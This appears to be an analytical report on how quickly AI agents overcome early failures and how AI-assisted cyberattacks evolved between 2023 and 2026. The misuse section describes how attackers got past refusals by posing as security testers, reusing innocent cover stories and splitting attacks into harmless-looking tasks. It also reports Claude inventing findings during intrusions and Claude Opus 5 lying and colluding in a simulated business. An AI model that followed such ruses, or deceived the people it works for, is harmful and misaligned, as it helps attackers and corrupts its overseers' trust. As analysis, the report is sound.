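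An agent usually leaves a full record of what it read and did, so developers can also turn a particular failure into a test for later models or into practice material for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems many times, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This training works best where a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

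Better tools and instructions can improve an agent's performance without retraining. For example, an agent that runs a shop and sells goods at a loss may improve as soon as its inventory system shows what it paid for them. An agent may also need only a paragraph of instructions to use new equipment that a person would have to practice with.

An agent can also retry with far smaller losses than an army can. Russia lost soldiers and vehicles in a failed assault at Vuhledar, while a failed run in a test environment uses some computing time, and the next run can start from exactly the same point. Some failures still have serious consequences, such as deleting a company's data or alerting a defender.

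Only someone with access to a model's internals can retrain it, but any user can switch to a newer model, add tools, rewrite the instructions or try again. A person whose attempt at misuse has failed therefore has several ways to get a better result without the developer's help.

### Learning from practice

A deployed model may learn nothing from its own failures, because its training normally ends before release and using it does not change its weights. An agent can write notes for its next attempt, but they help only if they contain the right lesson and the agent follows it.

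In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models improve at Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. It chose an obscure game that models were unlikely to know from their training. The models played the opening part of the game 10 or 30 times, with the rulebook, a card database and a map. Epoch AI encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes, and counted only the last fifth of their games towards their score.

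The models barely improved. An experienced human player achieved about 20 of the 21 objectives, and all three of the main models stayed far below that throughout. They kept making the same tactical mistake, which was to chase objectives without first dealing with threats. This cost them 2.1 cards of "fatigue" per round, compared with 0.6 for the expert and 3.5 for random play. They also tried few of the 32 broad types of card deck, although the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. A strategy guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. (Epoch AI later wrote a more detailed guide, which helped more.)

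Scores had risen modestly over the previous year, but only because newer models started out better. Epoch AI concluded that AI systems were still fairly limited by what their training had covered, but acknowledged that the models might do better with a better set-up.

Newer models soon overturned the main result. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, another Epoch AI article, reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games. So the inability to learn from practice was itself an early failure that newer models fixed.

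An agent's scores can also rise for other reasons. SnipVote's *GPT-6.1 Sol agent's correct answers grow* (2026), a machine-written digest of a research paper, describes an agent whose correct answers nearly doubled over repeated episodes. More than half of the newly correct answers cited only old evidence, which suggests the agent was partly guessing or recalling what it already knew.

### Why a small gain can look like a leap

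Most real tasks consist of many steps. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the whole task, the probability of finishing is

*p<sup>n</sup>*

An agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time finishes a ten-step task only 11% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 60% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 90% of the time.

| Success per step | All 10 steps | All 50 steps | Steps at which the chance of finishing falls to half |
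|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% | 3 |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 693 |

An observer who sees only whether the task got done would think that an agent with an 80% success rate at each step was hopeless and one with 95% was fairly good, though they differ by only 15 percentage points per step. For longer tasks, the jump in task success is sharper and comes at a higher per-step rate. With 50 steps, the 95% agent also looks hopeless, but at 99% it would succeed more often than not.

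AI agents can often notice and correct their mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 80% of steps right at first and repairs three-quarters of its errors. Its effective success rate per step is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 95%, so its chance of finishing ten steps rises from 11% to 60%. Better error-checking can therefore make an agent much more reliable even if its basic skills have not changed.

Assuming that steps succeed or fail independently can make an agent's chance of finishing a task look too low or too high. If a single condition decides whether all ten steps succeed, an agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time finishes the task up to 80% of the time. But if the agent can never do one of the steps, it will never finish, however good it is at the other nine. To judge how close a failed attempt came to success, evaluators need to know whether the agent made a random slip or met something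 it could not do.

The same distinction determines how much retries help. If an agent has an independent 11% chance of success each time, ten tries give it about a 68% chance of at least one success. But many failures are not random. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries could help with the mixed third but would probably do little for the tasks it always failed. Somebody also has to recognise the successful try, which is easy for a program that either runs or crashes and harder for a business plan.

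### From minutes to a working week

Auto-GPT, the program behind ChaosGPT, attracted a lot of attention in 2023, but users found that it often got stuck in loops or lost track of its goal. It was based on much the same idea as later agents, but the models it used were not reliable enough to make it work.

METR's main measure of progress since then is the time horizon. METR first has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. In a simple version of such a curve, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

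1 ÷ [1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>]

where *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and agents are often several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

The length of tasks AI agents can complete has grown quickly, as the table shows. The figures for GPT-2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 come from the blog emptysqua.re, those for the two Opus models from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the latest from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

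| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | nearly 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. The latest estimate is 3.6 months, which means roughly a tenfold increase in a year. Even people who follow the trend closely have underestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as a high estimate. Within weeks she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

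The individual numbers are rough. METR warned that its old set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's November update, which added much longer tasks. Even if the latest figure were far off, most of the increase since 2019 would remain.

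A more basic objection, made in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR agrees that they are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions, mostly automatic scoring and little need for knowledge of a particular workplace. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

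A 50% success rate is also too low for many purposes. If *k* in the formula is 1, an agent with a horizon of 40 hours succeeds 80% of the time on ten-hour tasks, but reaches 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. This unreliability would be a serious obstacle to a harmful plan that allows only one attempt, but much less of one if someone can try the plan a hundred times.

### An AI shopkeeper

In June 2025 Anthropic described Project Vend, an experiment in which its model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. Claudius lost money, let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius but saw clear ways to fix most of the failures.

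Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes how Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs replaced the model running the agent Claudius, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. They gave Claudius customer-tracking software, a web browser, and an inventory system that always displayed what it had paid for each item. They also made it check prices and delivery times before it promised anything. They did not train a model specially for the job. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business added machines in New York and London.

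Anthropic ranked the compulsory checks among the most useful changes and compared them to the procedures of a human bureaucracy. Adding a second AI agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius, so it had many of the same blind spots. The model, tools and instructions all changed during the same period, so the results cannot show how much each contributed. Some of the improvement also came from customers, who had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

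Claudius remained easy to manipulate. It was ready to sign a contract for onions until an employee pointed out that US law bans such contracts. It also came to believe that staff had elected one of their colleagues as the actual chief executive. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that when Wall Street Journal reporters got a machine of their own, they persuaded the AI to give away its entire stock and drove it into bankruptcy. The article also describes a full-sized shop that Andon Labs' AI was running in San Francisco in September 2026, with few customers and mounting losses.

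Progress has been steadier in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives each model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. Suppliers may try to cheat the model, deliveries arrive late and unhappy customers demand refunds. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average and GPT-6 Astra with about $15,500. The best result has risen by roughly $800 a month.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems invent their own businesses and try to make money from actual customers. The 15 businesses on display in December 2026 had made 12 sales in total, and each had lost between 18 and 503 dollars. These results suggest that success in a simulated market transfers poorly to a real one. They do not establish that the systems will fail, because new businesses started by people often lose money at first too.

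A newer model can also have the opposite fault from an older one. Claudius was too eager to please. *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) relays TechCrunch's account that Claude Opus 5 lied and colluded to make money in Andon Labs' simulation. Claudius's behavior in the first shop was therefore a poor guide to how hard AI agents would bargain about a year later.

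### Coding tests that wore out

Coding agents improved so quickly that researchers had to keep replacing the benchmarks they used to test them. SWE-bench, from 2023, gave models real bug reports from open-source projects and checked their repairs by running each project's tests. The best model in the first experiments fixed about 2% of the bugs. In August 2024 OpenAI helped release SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that human reviewers had checked for fairness. GPT-4o solved about a third of them, and by late 2025 the best models solved about 80%.

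Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, so part of their apparent progress may have been memory. Many of the automatic tests that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions. Passing the automatic tests was a low standard too, since human maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed them, often for poor code quality.

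Newer tests are harder, but Anthropic's Fable 5 had already scored 80.3% on one of them, SWE-Bench Pro, by June 2026, according to *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 58.6%.

Researchers introduce harder tests as models master the old ones, so someone who looks only at scores on the newest test can underestimate progress. To judge progress, they have to follow the same test over time or find out how the new one differs from the old.

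### Driverless cars

Driverless cars did badly at first, improved quickly, and then progressed much more slowly than many people expected. In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a million dollars to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best travelled less than eight miles.

Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a similar course of 132 miles. This is partly because a modest improvement in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing a long task. For illustration, a vehicle with a 95% chance of getting through each mile would complete 142 miles about once in 1,500 tries. With a 99% chance per mile, it would finish 24% of the time, or about 350 times as often.

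City streets were much harder to drive than a desert course without pedestrians. Google began its driverless car project in 2009. The project became Waymo, which first opened a service without safety drivers to the public in 2020. By November 2026, its cars gave more than half a million rides a week. According to Waymo's own analyses, its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

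Waymo's cars have still made mistakes in unusual situations. In May 2025 the company recalled its software because some cars had driven into gates and chains. That December it issued another recall because some had driven past stopped school buses.

The low crash rate is compatible with the recalls, because a self-driving car can be safer than human drivers on average and still handle a rare situation worse than almost any of them would. Failures in rare situations are slow to fix, since the cars may have to drive millions of miles to encounter one, while a software agent can practise a task thousands of times in a day if its developers can build a realistic copy of the task.

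### Work that needs judgment

Models still do poorly at much of the work that can't be checked automatically. In a first round of tests in October, Epoch AI tried six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. It concluded that AI could "not yet" do its work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models did any task to the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff. Two of the six were the top models on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, so even the best benchmark scores do not guarantee good work in a real job.

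METR found a similar weakness in its November update. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its employees judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised.

Such results fairly describe late 2026, but they are weaker evidence of how long the weakness will last. A pass-or-fail standard can hide progress, because a model might improve a great deal before it passes. Models have also overcome other weaknesses within months. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) found that the best models went from barely beating this strategy video game, which requires planning many turns ahead, to winning over 90% of games at the easiest setting. According to Mantell and Stewart, this took six months.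 At the hardest setting, the models still won no more than 20% of games.

### AI that speeds up its own repair

If AI helps develop its successors, developers may fix failures sooner. METR investigated this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews with employees and a review of internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use.

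METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, a weakness that would once have taken a year of general progress to overcome would take about six months. METR based this estimate mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

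Other reasonable ways of calculating the estimate give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduces it to 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the evidence might help other developers.

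In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster methods would have to improve to double the pace of AI progress if computing power kept growing at the same rate. Methods would have to improve three times as fast if the two had previously contributed equally to progress, and 2.5 times as fast if methods had contributed two-thirds. To allow for some uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

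Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, and the rate of improvement is proportional to

√(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so working two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easiest discoveries are made first and later ones take more work. This roughly matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimate the effect of AI on their work at about twelve times.

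These figures are in some tension with the evidence on judgment. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports, based on early results from another Epoch AI test, that AI cannot yet do so. But AI can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them, just as a faster computer can. It is harder to tell whether the acceleration will continue. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent this, and takes very seriously the possibility of AI that improves itself without human help. But if discoveries are getting harder, as Cotra argues, AI's contribution may have to keep growing just to maintain the current pace. One year of data from one company is not enough to tell which effect will be stronger.

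### Weaknesses that may last longer

How quickly developers fixed past failures is a poor guide to how quickly they will fix some others. One reason is that the best-known examples come from tests that researchers designed to detect improvement. Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers partly because it wanted a game that models start out weak at but that nothing obviously prevents them from getting better at. A collection of such tests will make AI weaknesses look more temporary than they usually are.

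Developers also fix what they notice and care about. Few people buy a model to play an obscure board game, and Epoch AI thought that companies could probably have improved their models' play in July if they had made it a priority. A harmless oddity may therefore persist for years even though it would be easy to fix. Developers may avoid training models in dangerous abilities, but general improvements in planning and coding will still strengthen some of those abilities.

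An agent's weakness can also persist because its opponents adapt. Claudius got better at ordinary trade, but its customers found new ways to trick it, much as insurgents in Afghanistan kept finding ways around new defences against their bombs. An agent that tries to deceive or rob people faces the same difficulty, since its victims can become more careful.

How fast AI agents improve at a harmful task depends a good deal on how quickly they can find out whether they succeeded. Hacking gives fast, clear feedback because a program either gets into a system or does not, and developers can build thousands of practice targets. Agents will therefore probably improve at hacking about as fast as they improve at coding. An agent trying to build a secret organisation over several years would get slow, ambiguous feedback and little chance to practise, so its early failures could remain a fair guide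 to later danger for longer.

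## How attempts to misuse AI have changed since 2023

People who misuse AI benefit from better models as other users do, but they also have to get past developers' safeguards and their victims' defences. Few of them seem to have attempted much in 2023. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public dataset of reported cyberattacks in which attackers used AI or probably did, lists only five for that year. All five relied on faked voices or faces. In one, a caller used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. By November 2026, Google was describing an attack that AI had carried out from start to finish.

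Many attempts to misuse AI since 2023 have failed. Sceptics often described those failures accurately, but in hacking their descriptions soon went out of date. There is much less evidence in biology, where a careful experiment with 2025 models found little benefit from AI.

### One observer over two years

The Google Threat Intelligence Group tracks hackers and has published regular reports on how they use AI. These reports are easier to compare with each other than claims from different companies, although the group's evidence has varied. The first report concentrated on Google's model, Gemini, while later ones also drew on investigations of break-ins.

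That first report came out in January 2025 and covered the previous year. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reports that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used Gemini to research targets, translate text and fix code. They failed when they asked for openly malicious help or tried to use Gemini against Google's own products. Google concluded that AI let attackers work faster and in greater volume but had given them no new capabilities. Alex Delamotte, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, broadly agreed, but pointed out that attackers could get plenty of useful code without asking for anything that looked malicious.

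In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described five malicious programs with new AI features, most of which queried a language model while they ran. One of them, PROMPTFLUX, was designed to have Gemini rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. But its author had switched off the self-rewriting function, and Google found that the program could not yet compromise a victim's computer.

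A crude program that is easy to detect can still steal files from someone with poor defences. Ars Technica reported that all five programs failed to work and were easy to detect. This was fair to PROMPTFLUX, but Google listed three of the five as already used in real operations. Russian government hackers had used one of those three against Ukraine to collect documents.

The same report described a hacker linked to China who learned how to get around a refusal from Gemini. The hacker repeated the request with an innocent cover story, got a useful answer, and then used the story again for other requests. An Iranian group carelessly asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's own control server and an encryption key, and this information helped Google disrupt its campaign.

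In the February 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google had still seen no breakthrough that would "fundamentally alter the threat landscape" and no evidence of attackers using AI agents in practice. Yet Anthropic had described a large campaign that used them three months earlier. Google was reporting only what it could see, so readers would have been wrong to conclude that no such attacks had happened.

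Google's next report, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of May 2026, described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about. The criminals planned to use this one on many victims at once, and Google thinks it may have stopped them.

Google had "high confidence" that the attackers had used an AI model, though not Gemini, to help find the flaw and write the exploit. It based this on the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. This evidence is plausible but indirect. The exploit was also limited, since it worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. Within months, journalists described the case as "confirmed", a stronger word than Google had used.

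In September 2026 Google reported that AI agents had stolen thousands of credentials, such as passwords and access keys, in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker, probably motivated by money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then built a team of agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions. The agents solved problems as they came up, without an operator. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* notes that this speed and scale usually require a larger group with more resources. Even so, Google said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack. One espionage group had tried to build a system for automated break-ins, without success.

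Two months later, Google said it had found an attack that its analysts believe AI ran without a person involved at any stage of the intrusion (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The system looked for flaws in widely used software, then wrote and used exploits for them. Data on the attackers' server suggested that they had targeted French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google did not name a group, but it inferred from comments in the code that the attackers spoke Russian.

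People still had to build the system and start it. One of its files included instructions for the user on where to enter access keys. "Without a human in the loop" therefore applies only to the break-in. Google's claim that this was the first such attack is less certain than its claim that the attack happened, because an earlier one could have gone unnoticed.

### The espionage campaign run with Claude

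In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. It attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. China's foreign ministry replied that China does not support hacking. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins. Over ten days it traced the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

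Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks. The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences, and their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Claude already had the necessary skills, so the hackers only had to persuade it to use them. The deception worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually exposed them.

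Once a person had chosen a target, Claude mapped its systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. After a break-in, it searched the stolen data and sorted it by likely value as intelligence. People had to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes on review and approval.

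When hackers used Claude in attacks, it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check its results carefully, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Most of the dispute was about Anthropic's estimate that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* relays doubts about this figure from Dan Tentler, a security specialist, and others. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* describes two further objections. The first is that independent researchers had found that agents still needed human input to carry out multi-step tasks, and were little better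 at automating attacks than tools that had existed for decades. The second is that the campaign relied on common hacking tools that security teams already knew how to defend against.

Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work depends heavily on how work is measured. Anthropic based it on the speed, number and pattern of requests, and at its peak Claude was performing several operations per second, faster than any person could. But counting operations gives a routine scan as much weight as the decision to break into a government agency. People also built the software that coordinated the agents. Claude could well have done most of the labour while people made most of the important decisions.

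The low number of successes is also hard to interpret. If "a handful" means three to five, the hackers got into 10 to 17 percent of their targets. Nobody has published how often the same group succeeds without AI, so it is unclear whether Claude made its attacks more likely to work. Claude clearly reduced the human labour each attempt required, so the same number of people could attack more targets.

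Google's description of unattended break-ins a year later undercut the objection about multi-step tasks. The objection about familiar tools held up longer. Anthropic itself wrote that the hackers' software mainly connected existing tools, but it drew the opposite conclusion, that other groups can quickly copy an attack that needs no new invention.

### Other attackers adopt the method

Less than a year later, Anthropic reported that this had happened. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It found the 2025 way of working among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state espionage services to lone individuals.

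| Attackers | Targets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Took email from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Companies and their customers | In one case, took over 2,100 sets of access tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours |
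| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | About 50 organisations | Broke into an education company and a retailer, and took citizens' records from a government agency |
| Lone French-speaking activist | European political parties, media and think tanks | Took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions |
| Russian-speaking criminal operation | About 30 AI companies in four days | Stole access keys from an AI company, but never reached the unreleased Claude model it wanted |

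The Russian spies had a working version of what PROMPTFLUX had only attempted. They used AI agents to check whether security products recognised their malicious software and, if so, to modify and rebuild it until it went undetected. Google had found PROMPTFLUX in June 2025, so anyone who dismissed the idea because PROMPTFLUX failed would have been proved wrong within about fourteen months. But nothing suggests that the spies improved PROMPTFLUX. They were a different and much better organised group with more capable models. Germany's gas attack at Ypres likewise owed little to the failed shells at Bolimów.

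Attackers also began using AI to look for new flaws, in addition to using standard tools. The Chinese-speaking group's agents worked on network equipment around the clock and found more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in a month. The activist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw, and the attack succeeded against at least four websites.

Anthropic concluded that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* gives the Chinese undergraduates as one example, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Their case is good evidence that AI lets a few trained people do the work of many, but much weaker evidence that it can replace the training. Anthropic similarly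 concluded from 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they coordinated AI systems rather than for their technical skill.

Anthropic also warned that it had chosen the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data in these operations, and some attackers were careless. One left a server's address and several access tokens exposed.

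### What the incident counts can show

*AI Hacking Incidents* is broader than any single company's reports. It distinguishes attacks in which AI only assisted a person, for example by writing a convincing email, from those in which AI carried out part of the attack itself.

| Year | Reported incidents | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
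| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

Of the 92 cases in which AI carried out attack work, it ran the attack on its own in 25 and was partly autonomous in the other 67.

The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true share in 2024 had been 16%, the probability of finding no such case among 27 independent reports would be under 1%. The number of cases in which AI did attack work also rose, from about one a month in 2025 to more than seven a month in 2026.

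A change in reporting could explain more of the rise. After Anthropic's announcement in November 2025, investigators had good reason to look for signs of AI agents, and an attack by an agent became more newsworthy than another faked voice. In the dataset, the ratio of attacks run by AI to other attacks involving AI went from 13:67 in 2025 to 79:98 in 2026. If the true ratio had stayed the same, publishers would have had to become about four times as likely to report an attack run by AI, relative to the others. That is possible, but it would be a large change for one year.

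The evidence for individual cases also varies in strength. *AI Hacking Incidents* grades 146 of its 289 incidents as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. Only 57 have reports from two or more independent publishers. It warns that it counts what people noticed and wrote up rather than what happened.

Many of those publishers have something to sell. Google sells security services, and Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign recommended that security teams use AI for defence. Both benefit from the attention that announcing a "first" brings. But AI developers also have reasons to say little about crimes committed with their own products. The most credible details are those that make the story less impressive. For example, Anthropic had no obvious reason to make up the false findings it attributed to Claude, or to understate the number of successful break-ins.

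The dataset also misses some attacks, and may be missing more over time. SiliconANGLE reports that hackers with suspected links to China ran openly available models inside hijacked cloud systems, where no AI company could monitor their requests. If skilled attackers move to such models, careless attackers will make up a larger share of those in developers' reports, which may make attackers in general look clumsier than they are.

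Governments have less commercial interest in how they report attacks. Switzerland has confirmed five attacks by AI agents, four of them successful, but so few cases are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The authorities are also more likely to hear of attacks that did damage. If they learned of every success but only one in ten failures, the one known failure would represent ten, and the true rate would be 4 in 14, or 29%. The Swiss cases are good evidence that agents can succeed against real targets, but weak evidence of how often they do.

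### Noise, defences and old methods

Automated attackers tend to be easy to notice. According to Otto, Google found that the new tools trade stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces for investigators. After developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. AI had probably written many of them, and most did not work.

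These failures are only mildly reassuring, because attackers lose so little by failing. If 95% of 300 exploits are useless, attackers still have 15 that work. Speed also matters more than stealth to a thief who can finish before anyone responds, though a spy who hopes to stay in a ministry's network for years has more to lose from attracting attention.

Google's count of zero-days in use rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in the earlier part of 2026, and then to 22 in August. This fits the idea that AI is helping attackers find flaws, but August may have been unusual. Better detection would also raise the count, because it includes only the zero-days that somebody catches.

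Defenders are using AI for the same purposes. Google's Big Sleep agent looks for flaws in software, and its CodeMender agent fixes them. Anthropic's investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data from the espionage campaign. If both sides improve equally, the success rate of attacks could stay flat, as it did for the insurgents' bombs in Afghanistan. AI would then increase the damage mainly by making attempts cheaper and more numerous.

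But defenders do not all improve at the same pace. Google can fix its own software quickly, while a hospital or a small town may take months to install the fix. Anthropic fears that AI agents that rebuild malicious software as soon as a security product detects it could, "at least in theory", get ahead of the people who write the detection rules.

The largest theft of 2026 used mostly conventional methods. In late October, hackers stole about 6.3 billion dollars from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group it had also blamed for stealing about 1.5 billion dollars from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. Binance's own investigation found that the hackers had prepared for months, held fake job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

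The tool belonged to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that this was the only new element, and that the hackers could have done everything else without AI. Patient, experienced people were still the main danger in this case. The theft also shows that companies can make attacks easier by giving AI tools access to valuable systems, even if the attackers have no better AI than before.

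### Biology is different

Unlike a hacker, someone attempting to make a biological weapon has to obtain materials, carry out delicate physical work and wait for results that may be hard to interpret. Aum Shinrikyo failed at this for years despite having millions of dollars and trained staff. Better advice from an AI model might remove some of these obstacles, but others would remain.

Models do well on written tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic has reported that Claude outscored experts answering questions in their own specialities on several of these tests. It also cautioned that a quiz cannot show whether this knowledge is useful in practice, and that evaluators need to study real people in realistic situations.

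In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. Between June and August 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that represented skills someone could misuse. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose a convenient measure of success afterwards.

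AI made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed the core set of tasks. About 5.2% of the AI group completed them, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

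The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect. If mid-2025 models could have turned most novices into competent laboratory workers, far more than 5% of the AI group would have finished. The trial is much weaker evidence against a moderate effect, because so few people in either group finished. With about 77 people per group, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so the results are compatible with AI nearly doubling the completion rate. A trial would need roughly 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

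The trial's result applies to the models that people used in the summer of 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, and users may have become better at working with them. The trial is still a good reason not to infer practical skill from test scores, even for newer models, but it cannot show how large the gap between scores and skill is now. Measuring that gap would take another trial with current models, preferably with enough participants and some tasks that more than a few novices can complete.

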